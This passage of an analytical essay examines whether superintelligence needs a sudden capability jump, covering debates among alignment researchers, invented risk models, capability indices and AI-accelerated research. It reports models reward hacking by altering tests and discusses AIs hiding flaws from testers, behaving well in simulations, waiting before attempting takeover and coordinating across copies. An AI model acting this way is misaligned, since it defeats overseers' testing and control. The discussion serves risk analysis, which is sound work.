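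A better example for the book's side is reward hacking, where an AI earns a good score by cheating, for instance by altering the tests meant to check its code. According to one participant, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 all did this egregiously in some cases. The companies knew about the problem before releasing the models but couldn't solve it in time, although it caused their customers a good deal of trouble. The same participant said the problem had since become less severe and would probably continue to do so until AIs became superhuman.

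The record up to 2025 therefore supports Collier only to the extent that developers do learn from one release to the next, sometimes slowly. But none of the AIs released in that period could have taken over the world, so people were still alive to fix the failures.

### Practice on weaker AI

Harms compared superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have spotted too late to try deflecting it more than once. Engineers already have spacecraft and know a lot that would help. They still get only one attempt, whether or not the asteroid resembles anything they have dealt with before, because a mistake would be worldwide, lethal and irreversible.

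The comparison shows that people might have only one chance with a dangerous superintelligence even if everything they learned from earlier AIs was relevant. Collier was therefore wrong to infer that Yudkowsky and Soares think present research is useless. Harms believed they consider it insufficient, because the problem is very hard and people won't be able to learn from many of their most important failures.

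Harms also made the best case he could for gradual progress. People might be like players of a role-playing game who fight weak enemies until they are skilled enough to face the final boss. They would often fail to align weaker AIs, and those failures would teach them how to align the ones that could kill them. Harms thought there was some truth in this and favoured a long, slow period of study. But he didn't think it gave people "more than one shot", because if a weaker AI tries to take over and fails, people may learn something useful but still have no experience of an AI strong enough to succeed.

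Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had already made much the same distinction. He agrees with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. He rejects the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then, and he says that Yudkowsky often shifts from one claim to the other.

Harms is right about the number of attempts. A surgeon's first operation on a living patient is a first attempt, however many operations the surgeon has practised on models. But the patient would care a lot about that practice, and about how closely the models resembled a person. We can infer very little about the chance of failure from "one shot" alone, because that chance depends mainly on how much of the earlier learning carries over. A large step between AIs would be one reason it might not carry over, though there may be others.

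Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment to launching space probes, running nuclear reactors and securing computers, where mistakes have severe consequences. One commenter believed that a gradual approach would probably work if developers took those comparisons seriously. But to the commenter, most people who mentioned gradual progress seemed to treat it as a reason not to, and the commenter expected them to fail because they weren't attempting the challenge.

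### Whether there is an "it" to align

Matthew Barnett, another commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, disputed that there would ever be a special "it" that people had to align on their first try. He expected successive waves of AIs to take on more and more control of the world, without any one of them making the crucial difference. If that happens, no single release has to be perfectly aligned, because developers can see what goes wrong and correct the next version, as they did after Sydney.

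One reply is that the argument is about the critical try rather than the first superintelligence. The critical try is the first time people run a system that would take control if it were misaligned, leaving them unable to correct the error. Running an AI that people can reliably switch off isn't a critical try, however capable the AI is, but running a less capable one could be if nobody could stop it.

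This reply leaves room for optimism. Someone could deny that a critical try will ever happen, arguing that by the time people build a superintelligence, other AIs and institutions will be strong enough to contain it. Or they could accept that it will happen but expect people to be much better prepared by then, with earlier AIs doing a lot of the research. Barnett took the first position, which the other commenter thought was fair enough. Collier's argument fits better with the second.

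Gradual progress may blur the critical try without making it less dangerous. Suppose that five successive AIs would have a 1, 5, 20, 50 and 80 per cent chance of taking over if they attempted it. Nobody could say which of them was "it". Yet if all five were misaligned and all five tried, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − (0.99 × 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.92.

Barnett could reasonably answer that this leaves out how people would respond along the way. If the second or third AI tried to take over and failed, that would be a very strong warning, and people would presumably change course before building the fifth. But an AI with poor odds of success has good reason to cooperate and wait, so the first four AIs may all behave well and give people no warning.

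Shlegeris had raised a related question in an earlier debate with MIRI's side. They argued that even arbitrarily gradual progress would bring huge problems, because the problems change in kind once AIs can take over. He replied that this depends on whether people would have seen the same behaviour in weaker AIs if they had looked harder. He also complained that his opponents kept switching between "this will happen" and "this would happen even if progress were gradual". Evidence that AI will improve suddenly supports only the first claim.

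### The period the book skips

The philosopher Will MacAskill thought the book left out the most important part of the story, the period when AIs go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In the opening chapters, he felt, Yudkowsky and Soares switch between discussing current models and strong superintelligence. During the period in between, people could use enormous amounts of AI labour to align the next generation of models. They would also get a much better idea of what the first superintelligences would be like.

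MacAskill would ask whether humans can align or control an AI slightly below human level, then whether humans and that AI together can manage one at human level, and so on, rather than whether humans can align a strong superintelligence. He thought that "sudden, sharp, large leaps in intelligence" now looked unlikely. AI might still go from automating AI research to true superintelligence within months or years, but that is slower than the days or even seconds Yudkowsky had once considered.

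The chain of overseers is a good answer to anyone who imagines unaided people facing a superintelligence. But it fails if any one overseer fails, which brings back the problem that the AI overseers may themselves be misaligned.

Shlegeris set out the gap in the book's argument more formally. He was sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if somebody built a superintelligence with current techniques in a world like today's. To reach the claim in the book's title, Yudkowsky and Soares need another premise. One option is that the world will look much the same when superintelligence arrives, perhaps because it will arrive very soon. Shlegeris didn't think they were saying this, since they don't claim to know when it will come. The other is that the world may look very different, with powerful AIs in everyday use and researchers with years of experience dealing with them, but that this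 won't change the outcome.

Shlegeris thinks this last premise is wrong and that the book says almost nothing to support it. He expects the years before superintelligence to offer many opportunities to reduce the risk, and would put most of the effort into using them. The premise doesn't mention a large step. A large step would make it easier to believe, because people would have less time with AIs that resembled the dangerous one. But the premise could also be true without one, if the problem is too hard to solve in the time available.

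Aaron Scher made roughly that argument in a comment on Shlegeris's review. He thought alignment research was at about the stage of alchemy, with no principled understanding of anything. In his view, Shlegeris was hoping that AI assistance would take the field from alchemy to the equivalent of a successful first Moon landing in about three years. Scher said people were right to find this very crazy at first glance, though after some thought he found it only moderately crazy. Three years might be too short even if progress came in hundreds of small, carefully tested steps.

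Shlegeris also thought Yudkowsky and Soares were reasoning about the wrong superintelligence, because their arguments that an AI will develop badly misaligned goals and plot against people are much stronger for AIs of almost unlimited intelligence than for AIs that are barely superhuman. If AI improves gradually, people will meet the barely superhuman ones first. That may not be entirely good, because an AI only just able to take over might have to kill people to do it, even if it didn't want to, while one with overwhelming power could take over and leave them alive.

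Some people would agree with Collier that the argument needs a discontinuity, but say that one is coming. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that superintelligence will come from a kind of AI that is very different from today's language models and works more like the brain. It estimates that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. If they are wrong, experience with those models may be much less useful than MacAskill and Shlegeris expect.

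### Losing control gradually

People could also lose control without any AI seizing it. One commenter told Barnett that the point of no return might come without warning, long before an AI takeover. For example, someone in the same discussion had objected to a ban on AI development because more than a tenth of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, depended on AI. The commenter didn't think much stock value had depended on AI five years earlier, and wondered how much harder stopping would be in another five years.

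Investors bought shares expecting to make money, and each purchase made it slightly harder to change course. No AI schemed to bring this about. People might keep the legal power to shut AI down long after using that power had become unthinkable.

People could hand over decisions in the same way. In chess, human players paired with computers now make more mistakes than computers playing alone. One participant expected the human at the top of a chain of AI overseers to become redundant for the same reason. The participant remembered a 2015 workshop where a campaigner against autonomous weapons proposed that computers should never make life-or-death decisions. A man who worked on software for allocating donor organs objected. He was proud that a fair system made those choices instead of people who might be biased or corrupt. Similarly, people may first allow computers to drive and later tax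 or ban human drivers.

Each of these changes could be an improvement, but together they could lead people to hand over most important decisions and be unable to take them back. Shlegeris thinks it plausible that people will give up control, deliberately or not, to AIs much less capable than the wildly superintelligent ones in the book, so superintelligence is less central to his picture of the risk.

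A gradual loss of control wouldn't necessarily lead to extinction. If the AIs had good goals, people might be very well off under their management. Barnett also expected AIs to gain control step by step, and he thought people could correct the process along the way. A critic answered that the well-behaved AIs would have to outcompete the others even after people had lost the ability to correct them. That is hard if making AIs safe also makes them slower or less useful. It would be easier if customers preferred safe AIs, or if aligning them had little effect on their speed or usefulness.

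So an AI catastrophe doesn't need a large step, at least if permanent loss of control counts as a catastrophe. But the gradual version depends on competition, institutions and people's willingness to intervene, so it is hard to claim that it is certain. It also gives people more time to notice what is happening, though the stock market example suggests that noticing may not be enough.

### A model with invented numbers

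A small calculation can show where the two sides part. All its numbers are invented, so it illustrates the argument and doesn't estimate any real risk. Suppose that every new AI has a flaw in its goals. Let u be the chance that testing misses the flaw, and t the chance that a missed flaw proves fatal to humanity. The risk from one release is then

risk = u × t.

In this example, humanity as a whole scores 105 on a scale of ability. A flaw that testing misses is fatal with probability 0.9 if the AI is above that level and 0.02 if it is below. For now, the probability that testing misses the flaw, u, depends only on the size of the step. It is 0.1 after a 10-point step, because the new AI closely resembles the last one, and 0.6 after a 50-point step.

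On path A, a laboratory starts with an AI at 90 and climbs to 140 in steps of 10. The release at 100 adds almost no risk (0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002). Each of the four releases above humanity's level carries a risk of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the chance that at least one is fatal is

1 − 0.91⁴ ≈ 0.31.

On path B, the laboratory jumps straight from 90 to 140, and the risk is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. On path C, it makes an equally large jump from 30 to 80. Testing is just as likely to miss the flaw, but the AI is too weak for that to matter much, so the risk is 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012.

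| Path | Releases above humanity's level | Risk if u depends on the step | Risk if u is 0.6 for every AI above humanity's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 90 to 140 in steps of 10 | 4 | 0.31 | 0.96, or 0.54 if all four share one flaw |
| B: 90 to 140 in one step | 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| C: 30 to 80 in one step | 0 | 0.012 | 0.012 |

Paths B and C have steps of the same size, but B is 45 times as dangerous. A definition based only on the size of the step would treat them alike. Path A is safer than path B, as Collier would expect, but a risk of 0.31 is still terrible. If testing missed about 20 per cent of flaws after each small step, rather than 10 per cent, four small steps would be as dangerous as the single large one.

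Making the steps even smaller lowers the total risk only slightly if u falls in proportion. With steps of 5 and u at 0.05, each release above humanity's level is half as risky, but there are seven of them instead of four, so the total falls only to about 0.28. However small the steps became, it would never fall below about 0.27. Small steps bring the risk close to zero only if u shrinks faster than the steps do, or if each safe release makes the next one easier to check. MacAskill's chain relies on the second condition. If getting the AI at 110 right cut u to 0.02 for the three after it, path A's total risk would be about 0.14.

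The last column of the table changes one assumption. Suppose that an AI above humanity's level can see that it would win, and therefore hides its flaw well. Testing now misses the flaw 60 per cent of the time, even if the previous AI was almost identical. Path B stays at 0.54. Path A becomes much worse, because it gives disaster four separate chances:

1 − 0.46⁴ ≈ 0.96.

This treats the four releases as independent, which they probably wouldn't be, since a laboratory reuses its methods. If all four share one flaw, so that either all are fatal or all are harmless, path A's risk is 0.54, and taking small steps makes no difference.

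The model counts only sudden disasters, so it leaves out gradual loss of control. It also keeps humanity's level at 105, although, as Collier would point out, people might use each new AI to improve their defences. If they raised humanity's level to 125 in time, and u depended on the step, path A would have only two releases above that level and a risk of about 0.17.

In this model, the size of the step from one AI to the next affects u, and the AI's level compared with humanity affects t. Collier and Harms could agree on t and still disagree about the danger if they disagree about what determines u. If u depends mostly on the step, gradual progress gives people a real chance of survival, and anyone who thinks extinction is nearly certain has to argue that a large step is coming. If u depends mostly on the level, that person doesn't need a large step but has to explain why testing would fail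 so badly at that level.

Developers can learn how u varies with the size of the step by counting the flaws they missed in ordinary releases. They can't learn directly from those releases whether u jumps once an AI is able to take over, because none of the released AIs were able to. Researchers could put an AI in a simulated world where a takeover seems possible and see whether it behaves differently. But an AI that could tell the simulation from the real world could behave well in the simulation and still try to take over in the real world.

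## How large the steps in AI capability have been and could become

Whether gradual progress protects anyone depends partly on how large the steps are. Past releases provide some evidence, but the size of the steps depends on the scale used to measure them. Forecasters also disagree about whether future steps will resemble past ones.

### Steps on a general index

Most tests of AI are useful for only a few years, because early models score almost nothing on them and later ones get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, gets round this by combining many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fits a curve to each test, roughly of the form

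expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

Here C is the AI's score on the index, D is the difficulty of the test on the same scale, and a is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. An AI whose C equals D should get half marks.

The units of Epoch's capability scale are arbitrary. According to Globaia, a website that charts data on AI, Epoch sets the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150. Those models came out roughly a year apart, so 20 points is a substantial difference. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, so an AI with 160 points isn't twice as capable as one with 80.

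In Epoch AI's tables up to September 2026, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 (March 2023) to about 167 for GPT-6 Astra, a gain of 41 points in three and a half years. Epoch estimates that the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. This acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

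In Epoch AI's figures, the largest step from one record holder to the next in that period was 6.0 points, from OpenAI's o1-mini (136.64) to its o1 (142.67), released 96 days later. Epoch puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, or 3.7 points in 96 days, so o1 was only about two months ahead of the trend, which hardly counts as a discontinuity. The scores are uncertain, and at the extremes of Epoch's 90 per cent ranges the step could have been as small as 3 points or as large as 11.

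A more recent model may have broken that record. Globaia's chart, which uses newer Epoch data, puts GPT-4 at 122 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, at 174. Globaia calls the November rise a jump and leaves open whether it is a one-off. The size of the rise is hard to judge by comparing old and new tables, because Epoch recalculates every score as it adds models and tests. Epoch also moved the index to a different statistical method on 4 November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. GPT-4, though unchanged, scores about 4 points lower in the newer figures, a difference two-thirds the size of the step to o1.

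These numbers make it hard to choose a margin for the gap-relative definition. A margin of 5 points would have classified o1 as a superintelligence in December 2024, which few people would accept. A margin of 10 would exclude every record holder up to September 2026, but only because frequent releases kept each step small.

A high score on the index also doesn't guarantee that an AI can do a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

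### The same models on other scales

Progress looks far more abrupt on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI scored 0.50 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September.

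Those scores all come from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On the same day in September, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, which used features OpenAI had designed to help the model keep track of a long game. Changing the harness but not the model added 37 percentage points, more than all the progress from March to July.

Epoch's formula helps explain why a single test can make steady progress look sudden. The table shows how much a gain of 6 index points, about the size of the step to o1, would raise an AI's score on three invented tests with a = 0.2.

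| Difficulty of the test | Score before | Score after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 index points above the old model | 4.7% | 14.2% | About 9 |
| 3 index points above the old model | 35.4% | 64.6% | About 29 |
| 9 index points below the old model | 85.8% | 95.3% | About 9 |

The same improvement looks three times as large on a test of middling difficulty as on one that is very hard or very easy. The effect is stronger on a test that separates models more sharply. If a, which measures this sharpness, is 0.5, a gain of less than 12 index points can raise an AI's score from 0.5 to 62 per cent.

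A new model can improve much more at some tasks than at others. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 69.9 per cent on a programming test, up from 56.3 per cent for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. At controlling a simulated two-armed robot, the score rose from 27.6 to 64.9 per cent.

Sometimes a model sets the overall record without improving on the previous best in a particular field. Lee splits Epoch's index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra scored 166 overall, 2 points more than Fable 5.1. In mathematics it set a record of 170, but in software engineering it scored 164 against Fable 5.1's 167. If the gap-relative definition were applied to software engineering alone, Astra's step would be negative.

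The research group METR uses a more natural unit, time. It estimates how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. According to Globaia, this "time horizon" rose from 2 seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026, and has doubled every 129 days since 2023. Progress measured in doublings has been steady, but each doubling adds more hours than the last. Going from one hour to two adds one hour, while going from eight to sixteen adds eight.

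METR considers time horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present set of tasks. So the time horizon can no longer measure the size of the steps between the most capable AIs, and those steps matter most for safety.

The size of a step therefore depends on the measure used, and credible measures can support calling progress either smooth or abrupt. Astra scored 2 points higher than Fable 5.1 on the general index and more than doubled July's score on ARC-AGI-3, but it did worse than an earlier model in software engineering.

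### A step from a new kind of AI

All these record holders are large language models, which learn mainly by predicting human writing. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes forecasts a far larger step from a different kind of AI that learns more like the brain does.

Byrnes starts with the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which he regards as more or less one learning method repeated across about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building a brain fit into a fairly small genome, and people invented farming, science and rockets without any change in the brain's design. He concludes that there must be a fairly simple learning method that nobody has discovered and that language models lack.

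He then explains why the new kind of AI would seem useless until very late. Language models became useful early because they could imitate what people had written, though he thinks imitation also limits how capable they can become. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself. Until it did this well, language models would outperform it and few people would take notice.

Byrnes compares brain-like AI to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level took very little more. He expects that by the time a brain-like AI can do anything impressive, its developers will likewise have finished nearly all the difficult work.

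Byrnes guesses that going from "seemingly irrelevant" AI to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. He reads the forecast in *AI 2027* as implying millions of person-years for the same change, more than 30,000 times his highest estimate. He expects the change to take at most two calendar years and doesn't rule out it happening within a single training run.

He also thinks that one gaming graphics card might be enough to train a brain-like AI to human level. In that case, tens of thousands of groups could do it, and counting large data centres would be of little use. The system might become superintelligent while its developers were still exploring what it could do, so nobody would have years of experience with slightly weaker versions.

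Under the gap-relative definition, though, this step might be smaller than it sounds, because the best earlier system would presumably be a very capable language model. The brain-like AI could go from nothing to superintelligence while the highest score on a general capability index rose much less. Lessons from language models might still be useless for controlling the brain-like AI, so measuring only capability would miss much of what worries Byrnes.

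The forecast depends on his belief that language models will never become superintelligent, which he states in the essay without argument. His example of what they can't do is found a company and build it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. In November 2026 Anthropic said that Fable 5.2 had worked for eight days, coordinating more than a thousand copies of itself, and had written an operating system that runs on a laptop. That is still a long way from running a company, and programmers have published a great deal about how to write operating systems, but the result makes it riskier to assume that language models will stop short of long, independent projects.

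### Whether somebody would have found it already

Paul Christiano, the best-known defender of the view that AI will improve continuously, debated it with Yudkowsky in 2021. He argues that people rarely leave very valuable breakthroughs undiscovered. If an idea would make AI vastly more capable, many well-funded researchers have a reason to look for it, and somebody will probably build a worse version before anyone builds an excellent one.

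Christiano put the claim in terms of the world economy, which he expects to double in size over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with roughly 3 per cent in recent decades. If he is right, people will live through several years of obvious upheaval before anything faster happens. Byrnes instead expects superintelligence to arrive in a world that still looks much like the present one.

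Yudkowsky's main counterexample was human evolution. A modest change to the brains of apes produced a species that could reach the Moon, with no intermediate species that could get halfway. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build technology, so large gains in that ability could easily go unrealized until they arose by chance. AI companies are trying to build better technology, and they measure their progress constantly.

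Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a forecast on which they differed, and chose whether AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano gave this about an 8 per cent chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This is only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because he had considered the result about twice as likely as Christiano had.

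Byrnes concedes that a technology with huge profit potential rarely gains massive new abilities from a breakthrough that people could have made years earlier. He offers a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that remains unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. The solution might be short and elegant but still very hard to find.

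Suitcase wheels are a weak comparison because nobody was spending billions of dollars to improve luggage. The Riemann hypothesis is a better one because able people have searched for a proof for more than a century, but it shows only that an important idea can remain undiscovered. Christiano could accept that and still expect the first brain-like AIs to be clumsy and to need years of improvement.

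Byrnes considers the cortex his strongest evidence, because it proves that a learning method unlike today's works. The cortex less clearly supports his figure of 0 to 30 person-years, because evolution produced only finished brains, which don't show how long engineers would need to turn a crude copy into a good one.

Christiano's side also argues that developers could use AI's advantages over people before it reaches human level. Developers can run an AI faster, make it larger and copy it, and doing this early could make up for its other weaknesses. They would then have little left to gain from these advantages once the AI reached human level, whereas Byrnes expects the same advantages to carry a human-level AI quickly to superintelligence.

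Byrnes answers that this can't be true of everything. If progress is slow, he argues, there must be a particular obstacle that lets an AI do impressive work but keeps it well short of superintelligence. He says he can't see what that would be. One candidate, based on Hanson's account of Engelbart, is the need for thousands of small insights to make a new technology work. Byrnes expects researchers to find those quickly in the 100,000 or so papers on how the brain works. That may be optimistic, since by his own account nobody has yet used those papers to work out how the cortex learns.

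The two also disagree about how gradual progress must be to make people safer. Christiano hopes that well-behaved AIs will use up the opportunities a hostile AI would need, for instance by securing computers before it can hack them. Byrnes thinks a much more capable AI would find opportunities that earlier AIs had missed.

Byrnes thinks that dividing the path to superintelligence into stages doesn't solve this problem. If AI covers the whole distance G in k steps, at least one step must be G/k or larger. He thinks that even with five steps, one of them would be enough for an AI to far surpass everything that came before. Several hundred steps might be different, but he doesn't believe progress will be anywhere near that gradual.

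### AI that helps to build AI

Steps could also become larger without any new kind of AI if AIs speed up the research that produces their successors. Anthropic has tried to measure this by dividing the work of building its AI, Claude, into 378 kinds of task. Each month it rates how much of each kind Claude does, from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full automation).

Globaia reports that Claude "led" 1 per cent of the work in March 2026 and 26 per cent in August, meaning that it did most of a task from a general request and a person approved the result. Claude fully automated none of the work. Anthropic used Claude to rate the tasks, which is a weakness, but Claude's ratings matched a staff member's exactly 59 per cent of the time. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35 per cent of the time.

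Claude's share of the work doesn't directly measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude finished its 26 per cent instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Any larger gain has to come from helping people with the remaining work.

Figures for individual staff are far higher. In *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff with access to the best internal model felt about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and writing code faster doesn't shorten an experiment that has to run for a week.

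Estimates of the overall effect rose during 2026. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the speedup might plausibly have passed a factor of two already.

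METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on about eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. thezvi quotes its main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

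The clearest public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. On Globaia's reading of METR's chart, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since then. METR calculated that the pace had increased by a factor of 1.9, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8.

There are good reasons to treat this finding with caution. When METR added other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. The lower figure may be more accurate if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025 and has partly been catching up, but it may be too low if the rivals had tuned their earlier models to these tests. The finding also covers only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder,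 said many of the conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to know exactly how much AI was helping.

Even with this much access, people disagree about whether Anthropic has passed its own warning threshold for faster research. In May, METR (2026) found that the company hadn't adequately supported its case that the risk was low. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic decided the same month that its newest model did not cross it. thezvi argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the company can't be confident of this when METR's estimate is so close to two.

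### Whether a faster pace makes larger steps

If Anthropic releases a new model every four months, each model is 5 points better than the last at the company's earlier pace of 15 points a year, and nearly 10 points better at 29 points a year. If new models also arrived twice as often at the faster pace, each step would still be about 5 points.

New models seem to arrive often inside Anthropic. The Indian Express reports that the company finished training three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October. If they were about six weeks apart, a pace of 29 points a year would make each one a little over 3 points better than the last, about half the size of the step to o1. People outside the company see only the models it releases, so they face larger steps than the staff do.

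If a new model came out every six weeks and each gained 20 points, the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, the pace would be about 170 points a year, six times the rate METR found. Reaching that pace would take a feedback loop in which each improvement in AI speeds up the next. Writers at a publication called Scheme, cited by Globaia, point out that METR's data can't yet distinguish such a loop from a single jump in speed. They expect superintelligence in about 2030 instead of 2027 if the jump came from one unusually large training run and AI is speeding up research by only 1.2 to 1.5 times.

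In the AI Futures Project's model, 2027 brings about two years of progress at the old rate if the present pace holds, and four or five years, possibly far more, if there is a feedback loop. Three months before METR's report, even the most bullish of the forecasters gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up as large as the present one.

*Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a 2024 philosophy paper, gives several reasons to doubt that such a loop would keep accelerating. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Chip makers, for example, came to need about eighteen times as many researchers to keep doubling chip density as they needed in the early 1970s. Research also can't go faster than its slowest essential part, much as Amodei said of experiments in biology.

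METR looked for obstacles of this kind in algorithms, data and computing power, and saw no significant ones for the next twelve months. But its view changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis. The absence of obstacles over one year is also weak evidence about the following ten.

The paper's other main objection is that ability may grow much more slowly than the resources put into it. In chess, exponentially more computing power has brought only steady gains in playing strength. Epoch's index shows a similar pattern. Globaia says the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, yet the index has lately risen by only 14 points a year.

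The units of the index are arbitrary, and nobody knows how much capability a point represents at the top of the scale, so what looks like a steeply diminishing return may not be one. Fourteen more points might bring a slightly better programmer or an AI that can run a laboratory alone.

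## Whether an AI can be compared with all of humanity

Applying the humanity-relative definition requires knowing what humanity can do. Nobody has measured that, and it isn't obvious whose efforts to count. It also isn't obvious how many copies of an AI to count, since a laboratory can run one or ten thousand. Even once it is settled what to count on each side, it may be unclear which is ahead, because people and machines are good at such different things.

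### Who counts as humanity

Adding up everyone's abilities would overstate what humanity can do, because people compete, keep secrets and repeat one another's work. For example, the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for these problems only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, were also working on Navier–Stokes. A sum would count all these efforts in full, although they overlapped.

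Counting only what people can do together is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with real-world groups, but that varies with the situation. People cooperate more against a threat that everyone can see and less when they disagree about whether it exists. A hostile AI would gain by keeping people divided, so humanity's strength would depend partly on what the AI did.

People will have AI tools, and a comparison that leaves them out would understate what humanity can do. But those tools can't include the new AI itself. If they did, no AI could ever outperform humanity, because people using the new AI can do at least as much as it can alone.

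An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the world has 10 million researchers, and each does one unit of research a year without AI. People can bring 5 per cent of them together to work on any one goal, and AI tools triple each researcher's output.

| What stands on the human side | Units of research a year |
|---|---|
| The researchers people can coordinate | 500,000 |
| The same researchers with AI tools | 1.5 million |
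| All researchers, summed | 10 million |
| All researchers with AI tools | 30 million |

A new AI that does a million units a year is twice as productive as the coordinated researchers, but less productive than those researchers with their tools. At 12 million units, it also produces more than the sum of all unaided researchers. The highest threshold is sixty times the lowest, so an AI whose output doubled every four months would take about two years to go from one to the other. Two people could therefore accept the humanity-relative definition, agree on every measurement and still date superintelligence about two years apart.

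Counting AI tools as part of humanity seems the most sensible choice for judging danger, since people would use whatever tools they had. But if those tools made each researcher a hundred times as productive, "humanity" would mostly be an earlier generation of AI with people in charge. Outperforming humanity would then be much like being far ahead of the strongest AI that people trust, which is a version of the gap-relative definition.

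### One copy or ten thousand

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents directed by its mathematicians had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem. The agents found that the equations can sometimes "blow up", Quanta Magazine reported. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* puts the time at about 88 hours, plus 17 hours to write the proof in a form a computer could check. If all the agents ran throughout the 88 hours, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take a single agent about a century.

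"One copy" could mean a single chain of reasoning, all the agents working for one customer, or every computer running the same model. Counting copies doesn't help much anyway, because copies that work separately may add very little.

An experiment on unsolved mathematical problems provides some evidence of this. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports the results of repeated, separate attempts by GPT-6 Astra at the same problems. The model failed in all 172 of its attempts at 56 of the problems. On three others it succeeded twelve times in all, but at first look those twelve solutions contained only seven distinct arguments. It solved each of two further problems in one attempt out of three. Extra copies are useful in cases like that, since three independent tries with a one-in-three chance produce at least one success about 70 per cent of the time, but they are close to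 useless on a problem that the model can't solve at all by itself.

Copies of an AI that can divide up a problem, share partial results and check one another may do far better than copies that can't. This supports a suggestion from the debate about AI takeover to count copies together if they can coordinate, and to compare them with as much human effort as people can coordinate. The most cautious comparison would add up every AI in the world, but that would exaggerate the danger if rival companies' AIs worked against each other as the companies do.

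Copies of one model may coordinate unusually easily. If their goals come from their training, the copies will probably have the same goals. Each can also guess what the others will do by considering what it would do in their place, so they might act together even if a laboratory cut the connections between them.

The comparison should not count any AI on both sides. Whether an AI belongs among humanity's tools depends on whom it would work for in a conflict, and people may not know that in advance. In the earlier example, tools add 20 million units to the 10 million that all researchers produce unaided. If those tools worked for a new AI that does 12 million units, the human total would fall from 30 million to 10 million, and the AI total could rise from 12 million to 32 million. The humanity-relative definition is supposed to concern ability alone, but here people have to judge the systems'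 goals before they can add up each side's abilities.

### Minds that don't fit on one line

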